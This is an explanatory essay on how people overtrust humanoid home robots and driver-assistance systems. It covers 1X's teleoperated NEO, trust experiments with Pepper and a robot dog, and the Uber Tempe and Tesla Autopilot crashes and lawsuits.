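At UC Merced, more students followed a humanoid robot towards danger than followed a less humanlike one, although neither robot had shown that it knew the way. People often form an opinion of a robot from its body, voice and advertising before they have seen it do anything. The expectation gap is the difference between these early expectations and what the robot can do. Makers of household robots have a strong reason to widen this gap, because they have to sell a machine that few buyers have used.

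### How people infer abilities from looks and speech

Malle, Fischer and colleagues give the fullest account of the gap between robots' apparent and actual abilities in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*. They treat trust as a set of expectations, such as that a robot is competent or honest. In people, outward signs are fairly good evidence for such expectations. Someone who follows your gaze to a cup is probably attending to it and understanding what you say about it. But a robot can turn its head towards the same cup using a simple algorithm, without understanding the conversation.

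People also assume that a robot with one ability has the related abilities a person would have. A robot that asks "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to answer the same question, or to understand speech at all. Malle and colleagues give the more worrying example of a robot that can tutor a child but can't recognise that the child is choking on a toy. Seeing the robot teach well is good evidence that it can teach, but not that it can supervise. A parent may not notice the difference, because a human tutor could do both.

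Some of these inferences are almost automatic, and they depend on which human features the robot has. Torsos, arms and fingers lead people to think a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate. Eyelashes, skin and clothing suggest feelings and a sense of right and wrong. A designer could therefore make the same software seem more skilful by adding fingers, or kinder by adding a face.

Telling people what a robot can actually do may not be enough to stop them overestimating it. Few people read manuals, and Malle and colleagues doubt that explicit information can overcome a reaction to eyes, movement and speech. They cite an experiment in which people took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after being told it was a wax figure. However, imagining what a figure would see is very different from trusting it with a child. Malle and colleagues treat how well disclosure works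 as an open question for experiments.

Malle and colleagues' preferred remedy is for designers to leave out features that suggest more ability than the robot has, and to add abilities in small steps. Buyers of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, could misjudge little except how well it cleaned, and they could find that out by using it. Pepper, a humanoid made by the Japanese company SoftBank, had gesturing hands and a head that seemed to follow people, and its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine", but according to Malle and colleagues it had no internal model of emotion. The comparison is persuasive, though they predict from Pepper's design that people would overestimate it more than the Roomba, and did not measure whether they do.

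Limiting humanlike features is harder for a robot that is supposed to do general housework. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, an article for the Polish technology site CHIP, points out that such robots have humanlike limbs because of where they will work. A hand that fits door handles and dishes is useful, but it also makes the robot look skilled at using them.

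### NEO and its remote operators

NEO is a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X Technologies. It is about 1.68 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms, and has a soft body under a machine-washable cover. The company markets it for everyday help around the house, according to *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a blog post by Mchunu (2026) that relies on the maker's figures. Mielnik reported in July 2026 that buyers could pay $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and that the first robots were due in American homes at the end of the year. NEO would not be fully autonomous at first, and human operators would control it remotely.

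That same month, 1X released a video of NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, assembling Lego and picking grapes. In *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, a report for the Chinese site IT168, 钟 (2026) cites a WIRED interview that revealed that engineers had programmed some of these movements in advance or controlled them live. 钟 describes the business model as using AI for some tasks and remote staff for the rest, so that the company can get into homes early, collect data and gradually make the robot more autonomous. 钟 doesn't specify which tasks the AI can do without staff, and a buyer would need to know that more than the number of joints in the hand.

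The hands are impressive. 钟 lists 25 degrees of freedom, close to the 27 of a human hand, and sensors that detect when an object is starting to slip. But Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. A video of a skilled operator controlling the hands is evidence of how good the hardware is, not of what the robot can do on its own.

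Little had changed by late October. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that NEO was on sale but relied on an operator wearing a virtual reality headset. Sources differ on whether any customers had received one. Mchunu still described it as a pre-order on 9 October, while Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, a buying guide updated on 24 October, stated that it "ships to US homes". The guide is a weak source, so it is safer to treat NEO as available to order than as having a track record in ordinary households.

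Not all of 1X's competitors rely on remote operation. 钟 considers 1X clearly behind Figure, an American company whose robot had washed dishes under the control of an AI model earlier in the year. But viewers often can't tell whether the robot in a demonstration is being operated remotely. Token Runner, a small independent site, checked ten videos from six robot makers on 28 October for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously, one from AGIBOT was partly labelled, and five had no label either way. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. The text of 1X's post launching NEO on the social network X, which had 69 million impressions, also carried no label. The labels are the makers' own statements, and the site did not test whether the robots were working alone.

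Remote help makes calibration difficult even for an owner who pays close attention. Suppose NEO's software handles three requests in ten and succeeds at 90% of them, while operators handle the other seven and succeed at 98%. The owner sees a success rate of

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 95.6%.

If the connection fails, or the owner doesn't want a stranger looking around the bedroom, the software has to work by itself. If it manages only half of the harder requests, success falls to 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 62%. The owner's estimate was accurate for the service with operators but more than 30 percentage points too high for the robot alone. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise wherever operators take the difficult jobs and owners can't see when they do.

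When an operator controls a robot, the owner depends on that person as well as the machine. Mielnik mentions doubts about privacy, since an operator generally has to see the home to steer a robot through it.

Robot researchers also use hidden operators, a technique they call the Wizard-of-Oz method. Malle and colleagues warn that it can leave participants with inflated ideas about robots if nobody properly explains the trick afterwards. Two of the main experiments on friendly robots and trust used this method.

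### Attention and encouragement as substitutes for competence

The effect of a robot's looks alone varies. In *A study on the influence of service robots' level of anthropomorphism*, Abdi, Tojib and colleagues (2022) asked people to get sightseeing advice from a robot concierge in a simulated hotel. In the first study, people rated their likelihood of following the advice at 5.97 out of 7 when it came from a lifelike android and 5.19 when it came from Pepper. In the second, the android scored 5.95 and a plain tablet 5.48. In the third, the android and Pepper were almost level, at 5.64 and 5.53.

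The third study did find a weaker, indirect connection. People thought the android had more of a mind, those who saw more of a mind found the robot more persuasive, and those who found it more persuasive were more willing to follow its advice. But the study only asked people what they would do about fictional tourist attractions, where bad advice would do them little harm.

A robot's behaviour may matter more than its appearance. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested this with a robot dog, which couldn't speak and looked nothing like a person. Eighty students each searched an outdoor area with the dog for cubes carrying the key to a coded message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. It found useful cubes for half of the students, but for the other half it found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or chose useless ones. Within each half, the dog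 was attentive to some students and aloof with others. The attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the cube was useless. The aloof dog kept its distance and didn't react.

The students then worked on nine visual puzzles. For each one, they saw which of four possible answers the dog recommended before choosing their own. The researchers had told them that the dog was still in training and might be wrong. It was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the remaining six. The researchers counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog.

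The dog's attentiveness affected this count only if the dog had searched badly. Students then copied the attentive dog's wrong answers more often than the aloof dog's, and about as often as they copied the competent dogs. The pattern was stronger in the questionnaires. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its judgement, compared with 30% of those with the aloof and incompetent one. One student explained, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

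The puzzles provide weaker evidence than the questionnaires. Among dogs that had searched badly, the difference between attentive and aloof ones was right at the conventional limit of statistical significance, with roughly 20 students in each group. Some of the shared wrong answers were probably the students' own mistakes, and no group worked on the puzzles without a dog for comparison. But students in every group would make such mistakes, so they can't easily explain why attentiveness mattered only after a bad search.

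Manor and colleagues present the effect partly as something designers could use. They suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean and gesture cheerfully towards a worker to preserve the worker's trust despite occasional errors. This would help if the worker would otherwise stop using a good machine after one mistake, but it would also keep the worker relying on a bad one. Following somebody around a garden doesn't show that a robot is good at puzzles, so the trust it produced in this experiment was overtrust.

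A robot that talks can be attentive in more ways. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) used a small robot called Misty that worked without a hidden operator. Participants solved two puzzles with it. In one, they asked the robot yes-or-no questions to identify a culprit among 24 pictures. In the other, they searched technical logs for the location of a missing robot, and Misty could give only general advice. One version of Misty mostly answered questions and offered no encouragement or sympathy. The other responded to signs of difficulty, offering encouragement in 36% of exchanges and sympathy in 13%.

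Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, trust in the responsive robot averaged 67 out of 100 on one scale and 77 on another, compared with 39 and 59 for the plainer robot. Average accuracy on the puzzles was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the extra trust in the responsive robot may have been deserved. In Heron and Lau's coding of the conversations, it gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the plainer robot, and made unhelpful contributions in 2% instead of 8%. This help didn't clearly improve the final answers, though. The study is a small pilot, and Heron and Lau excluded five people because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. With those people included, the responsive robot's estimated advantage on the first scale fell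 from 15 points to 7, and the plausible range included no effect.

### An expressive robot with more to lose

If a robot's friendliness raises trust, its failure may feel like a let-down. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) followed people's reactions to a humanoid that started well and then behaved badly. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with the robot, Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The others met a motionless Pepper that followed the same script.

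Each man had three sessions with the robot. In each, they chatted for four minutes about a topic such as travel or music, then made decisions together. The man picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one he had not chosen. He also ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his ranking. In the first two sessions the robot behaved sensibly. In the third it interrupted, went off topic, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with bad logic.

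The researchers counted how often the participant changed his decision to match the robot's. They also gave him questionnaires, measured blood oxygen in the front of his brain with a sensor on his forehead, and took saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with affection.

The robot's influence over decisions fell by more than half once it began making errors, and trust dropped sharply for both versions. When the expressive robot made errors, the researchers saw more activity in brain regions people use to think about others' minds, but they did not see this with the motionless robot. Oxytocin rose during the errors. Among men who had the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpret the hormone here as a sign of wariness.

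It is not clear that the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive version. But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, written for a general audience, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who include the study's lead authors, say that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. They say expressiveness instead changed how people's brains handled the errors. Drexel University adds that lower trust carried over into behaviour only with the expressive robot. The firmest finding is therefore that errors damage trust in any robot. The evidence that expressiveness makes the damage worse depends more on brain and hormone measurements, and the researchers call their analysis of how these effects are linked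 exploratory.

Two other weaknesses are that the study tested no women and that the errors always came last in the main procedure, when the men were also more tired and perhaps bored. Topoglu and colleagues varied the order in further checks and found only small effects, though in the same direction.

People can lose more trust in an expressive robot than in a plain one without ending up trusting it too little. Suppose trust in the expressive robot falls from 80 to 40 and trust in the plain one falls from 60 to 40. The first drop is twice as large only because people overtrusted the expressive robot more at the start. People who stopped listening to Pepper when it talked nonsense were calibrating their trust well. To show that disappointment causes undertrust, researchers would have to find that people trust the expressive robot less than the plain one after identical errors, or refuse its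 help after it has recovered.

This result seems to contradict the robot dog experiment, where a social manner protected the robot from the effects of its errors. The kind of error may explain the difference. The dog was bad at searching but remained attentive throughout, and students knew it was still learning. Pepper's errors were failures of attention, such as interrupting, and they came after two good sessions. Its manner had led people to expect the attentiveness it then failed to show. People may forgive a friendly robot for dropping a plate but resent it for ignoring them, though none of these studies tested both kinds of error on the same robot.

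### The uncanny valley

The best-known warning against humanlike robots is the uncanny valley. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and cause unease instead. In his account, liking recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. The valley is the dip in a graph of liking against human likeness.

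Brain studies give some support to the idea that people react differently to near-human figures. *Scientists investigate human reaction to androids*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes an experiment by Ayse Pinar Saygin and colleagues with 20 people who had never worked with robots. Saygin proposes that the brain expects appearance and movement to match. According to CORDIS, people accept a figure that looks and moves like a human, or one that looks and moves like a robot, but have trouble when appearance and movement conflict. If this explanation is right, a robot that looks less human and moves stiffly should not cause the problem.

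Science News Explores' *This brain region may make lifelike robots creep you out* describes a 2019 study, led by the Cambridge neuroscientist Fabian Grabenhorst, that scanned the brains of 21 volunteers while they looked at pictures of people and of robots ranging from machine-like to nearly human. The strength of the uncanny valley effect, the unease that nearly human robots can cause, varied from person to person. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Cambridge's *Scientists identify possible source of the uncanny valley in the brain* that no single robot design suits or scares everybody. Grabenhorst expects that good experiences with a robot could change the brain's response to it.

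There is evidence that some people find some nearly human figures unsettling, but these two small studies don't show that every robot maker will run into a dip at the same point. They also measured reactions to figures on a screen, when no one had anything to gain or lose by relying on them. Unease differs from distrust, since a person may find an android creepy and still take its directions. In Abdi and colleagues' hotel study, the android did at least as well as the more cartoonish Pepper every time. The uncanny valley is therefore a poor safeguard against overtrust, and makers can avoid it by giving their robots soft, simplified faces.

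### Overtrust that grows through routine use

As people gain experience with a robot, their first impressions fade, but this may replace one kind of overtrust with another instead of closing the expectation gap. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they chose between an enjoyable jungle trip, shown in a video, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call relatives if it had failed. The cat would die if nobody stepped in after the second missed meal.

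The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died. Checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would have saved all of them, because participants would have noticed any two missed meals in a row. The average participant checked slightly less often than that in the first week and much less often by the third.

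It was reasonable for people to trust the robot more after three weeks of success. By the rule of succession, which also applied to the evacuation mazes, someone who began with no idea of the robot's reliability should, after 21 successful days, put its chance of working the next day at 22 in 23. That leaves about a 4% chance of failure, and a machine that has broken down once is likely to stay broken. Because the robot had not failed during those three weeks, people could not have learned from them what would happen after a fault.

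Ullrich and colleagues count people as overtrusting if they went on the jungle trip when the robot was failing. This measure depends partly on luck, since two people with the same opinion of the robot could check on different days and only one would lose the cat. The cat was also imaginary, and real owners might check more often. Among people who owned pets, 51% lost the cat, compared with 63% of the rest, but the difference could be chance. The weekly ratings are better evidence than the number of cats lost, because they show trust rising as supervision fell, before anything had gone wrong.

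The researchers had also tried to influence people before the trip. Some participants watched the robot prepare food successfully, and others watched it do the job badly. Initial trust was 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one. One week of successful feeding cut this 3-point difference to 0.8, and the demonstration had no reliable effect on how often people checked or whether the cat survived. Good or bad customer reviews mattered even less, and their effect on trust was gone after a week. At the end, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than those who had read bad ones (2.98 against 3.87). This resembles the disappointment Topoglu and colleagues describe, although this robot had no face and did not talk.

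### Language-model robots and supervised first sessions

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have changed what people can infer from a robot's speech. When Malle and colleagues wrote, fluent speech was often a recording or a script. A robot with a language model can answer the question it has just asked and explain sensibly how to load a dishwasher, but it may still be unable to load one. Its speech is now better evidence of what it knows, but people may also take it as evidence of dexterity, eyesight or judgement, which depend on other parts of the machine.

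It is still unclear how much this raises overtrust. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies in which people interacted with robots that used language models. They found mostly exploratory work with widely differing set-ups and measures, and they list appropriate user trust as an unsolved problem. When one study measures enjoyment and another measures completed tasks, researchers can't combine the results to find out whether people rely too much on robots that talk better. The reviewers searched for papers in July 2025, so the robots they cover used older models than those available by late 2026.

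In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (October 2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues criticise home robot makers for leading with expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully chosen videos, which build trust before buyers have seen what the robot can do. They call such trust "borrowed, not earned". They want makers to provide "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which users experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. For NEO, this might mean letting a new owner watch it try a full set of chores, including some it can't do, without an operator.

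They also propose standard signals for abilities and limits, which people would learn once and recognise on any robot, as they do with traffic signals. Each maker invents its own signals, so what an owner learns from one robot may be useless with the next. A common signal that a human operator had taken control would help keep people from crediting the software with the operator's skill.

Pagliarani and colleagues would test whether any of this works by comparing users' estimates of the robot's abilities with measurements. Users might guess how often the robot completes a handover or how hard it can push, and researchers would record overestimates and underestimates separately. They would also record what users do, such as how often they step in, because people's ratings often don't match their actions.

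These are proposals, and the pet-feeding experiment suggests that one session may not be enough. Watching the robot fail at the start lowered trust considerably, but the effect had mostly worn off after a week of good service. A first session at home would be more vivid than a short video, and could teach people which tasks to supervise instead of merely making them suspicious. Months of uneventful use could still weaken its effect. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise this danger. They regard overtrust that develops after many routine handovers as the most important case, and single-session studies can't detect it. The robot may also change as its software improves or its joints wear out, so owners would probably need to repeat the session whenever its limits changed.

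## Driver-assistance systems and inattentive drivers

People who left a robot to feed their cat checked on it less and less as long as it worked properly, and many did not notice on the days it failed. Millions of drivers have a similar task. Their cars steer, brake and keep their distance from other traffic, but the drivers must watch constantly and take over when the car makes a mistake. Engineers classify these systems, which include Tesla's Autopilot, Nissan's ProPilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, as Level 2 on a six-level scale of automated driving.

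Drivers of such cars are prone to automation complacency, which means they watch the machine less closely because it usually works. Looking away for even a few seconds can be dangerous.

### Why a good record weakens supervision

Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average, and the errors occur at random. The chance of driving *m* miles without an error is then e^(−*m*/10,000). The table applies this formula to people who use the system for 30 miles a day.

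| Miles driven | Time taken | Drivers who have seen no dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 month | 90% |
| 5,000 | about 5½ months | 61% |
| 10,000 | about 11 months | 37% |
| 20,000 | about 22 months | 14% |

Half of all drivers would go more than 6,900 miles without a dangerous error. Many would conclude that the car hardly ever makes one, which is more than a clean record can show. After 5,000 miles without an error, a driver can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the car makes one no more often than about every 1,700 miles.

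The harm these errors do depends on how many the driver catches. If an attentive driver catches 99% of them, one gets through every million miles. If the driver has stopped watching closely and catches only half, one gets through every 20,000 miles. If engineers then make the car ten times better, so that it makes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles, but the driver still catches only half, one gets through every 200,000 miles. That is five times as often as with the original car and an attentive driver. The improved car is safer than that original pairing only if its driver catches more than 90% of its errors.

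These figures are invented, but research supports the idea that people watch a better machine less closely. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting a failure when the system rarely fails.

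A car's small errors, such as wobbling in its lane, might help by reminding the driver to pay attention. But they can also mislead drivers about what the car can do, because correcting a dozen clumsy lane changes doesn't teach a driver whether the car will stop for a parked fire engine.

When the system does make a serious error, the driver has little time to react. A car at 70 mph travels about 31 metres every second. Someone looking at a phone has to look up, work out what is wrong and then brake or steer. If that takes three seconds, the car covers more than 90 metres before it begins to slow.

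### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber meant the software to do all the driving on a mapped route. During tests, an employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to step in if it failed. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The table combines the car's data with video from a camera facing the operator.

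| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, so that an attentive driver could see the pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to act | Still looking down |
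| About 1 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software also classified the pedestrian as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would soften a crash but not prevent it. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. That left the operator as the only protection. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time.

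The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record notes. The remaining operator had to use the tablet as well as watch the road, with nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. Earlier in the same trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds.

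Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal (2019), while the police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, criticizes the NTSB for naming the operator's failure as the probable cause after accepting that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and her inattention was clearly a cause, since an attentive person would probably have had time to act. But if most people's attention would drift in the same job, replacing the operator won't prevent the next crash. The NTSB seems to have accepted this, since it addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies.

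It is less certain that the operator overtrusted the car. She may have believed that it would drive safely without her attention, or she may have been bored and confident that no supervisor would check the video.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator at the wheel and a supervisor when that operator looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, though it had no figures on how well they worked.

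### Autopilot's crashes

Uber could train its operators, film them and give them a partner. Tesla sells its driver-assistance systems to the public, who mostly use them without training, filming or a partner. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. Its report closing the investigation, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the Tesla left a slippery road, and the other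 111 happened after drivers had accidentally turned off Autosteer.

Most of the frontal collisions developed slowly enough for an attentive driver to respond. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for under two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Thirteen of the 211 frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people.

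NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency inferred those expectations from the crashes and the car's design, and did not report asking the drivers. These drivers braked late for hazards that had long been visible, which is strong evidence that they weren't watching but weaker evidence of what they expected, since a driver may fall asleep without having any particular expectation of Autopilot.

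The 82% figure also covers only drivers who crashed. Attentive drivers usually avoided the collision and never entered the data, so the figure can't show how many Autopilot users are inattentive. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla receives data mainly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla's published comparisons of crashes with and without Autopilot usually count only crashes that set off these devices, so they can't show whether the system makes driving safer overall.

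In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane-centring paused when the driver steered by hand and then resumed. Tesla's Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which the agency thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on attention with a system that would operate in so many conditions.

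### Attention checks, warnings and names

A hand on the steering wheel was a poor sign of attention, because a driver could satisfy a Tesla's check while looking somewhere else. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes an earlier stage of the inquiry, which concerned Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. Where video was available, the emergency workers or their vehicles had been visible for an average of eight seconds before the crash. In 11 crashes, the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the data indicated that their hands were on the wheel. Nine of those cars gave no warning about attention until the final minute, and four never gave one.

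In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot by sending them a software update. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", though Electrek (2024) notes that the company disagreed with the regulator's findings. The update made some warnings larger and tightened the checks just after a driver turned Autopilot on and near traffic lights and stop signs. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

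NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent less than five months after the recall, reported 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the update. Before the recall, NHTSA had found 216 such crashes in roughly a year, or about 18 a month, so the later count may be an improvement. But that count was preliminary, and nobody can tell whether the risk fell without knowing how many miles were driven on the new software.

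The agency's own test is easier to interpret. With the camera inside the car covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, so that part of the update may have changed nothing for drivers whose camera is blocked. A feature meant to keep drivers from switching off Autosteer without noticing was also optional, and owners of recalled cars had to find it in a menu.

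A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it. Warnings might work better if they adapted to how much the driver trusts the car. Researchers have tested this idea in simulation.

Changing a system's name is easier than any of this. NHTSA argued that "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control, while rivals use more modest words such as "assist" or "team". A survey by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *What's in a Name?* (2019), gives this view some support. Teoh gave about 2,000 people the names of Level 2 systems without saying who made them. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. The name may influence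 owners less after a few weeks of driving, since they have more than the name to go on.

In May 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The case concerned a man who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine at about 70 mph. Tesla settled the case in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the name had affected how he drove.

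In a separate case about its "self-driving" claims, Tesla argues that there is no proof that every buyer in the class saw the statement at issue on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. This argument is reasonable for a web page but much less persuasive for a product's name, which every owner sees.

### The Benavides verdict

The main dispute over who is responsible for an inattentive driver began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend.

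In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Tesla says McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding, wasn't looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Tesla also said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The company describes its systems as driver assistance that requires a fully attentive person at all times.

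This argument has considerable merit. A driver knows whether they are looking at a phone, and the manufacturer may not. Drivers also sometimes cause crashes that people first blame on the software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

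The counterargument is that a manufacturer influences how drivers behave. NHTSA described the misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable, and rival companies had already built systems that required more of the driver. Even if no car in 2019 could have stopped in time at Key Largo, Tesla's design and marketing could have made McGee more willing to look away. According to the Associated Press, he testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake. He had an obvious motive to say so, but his testimony is rare direct evidence of what a driver believed.

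The jury's division of responsibility seems sensible because McGee should have kept his eyes on the road and Tesla should have expected that some drivers wouldn't. Drivers have to stay alert for thousands of uneventful miles, and telling them that they are responsible does more to settle who pays after a crash than to keep them alert. Tesla, however, can change how two million cars check drivers' attention with a software update.

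Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla in the case. In July the Chamber asked the court to reject any duty for carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued that very large awards discourage useful inventions, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They want the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive part to about $130 million, three times the compensation.

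### Full Self-Driving and sudden errors

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can change lanes, turn at intersections and respond to traffic lights in cities. It is still a Level 2 system, and Tesla now adds the word "Supervised" to its name. Two federal investigations concern whether drivers can supervise it well enough even when they try.

The first is about traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, mainly of cars running red lights or entering lanes of oncoming traffic. They include 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some cars appear to have stopped properly at a red light and then driven through it. NHTSA accepts that the driver "remains fully responsible", but it is asking whether drivers have time to supervise an unexpected manoeuvre. A driver whose car is waiting correctly at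 a light has little reason to expect it to move off, so being slow to stop it would not necessarily be a sign of complacency.

The other investigation is about poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can obscure their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system failed to recognise the reduced visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of them. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the inquiry to a stage that often comes before a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

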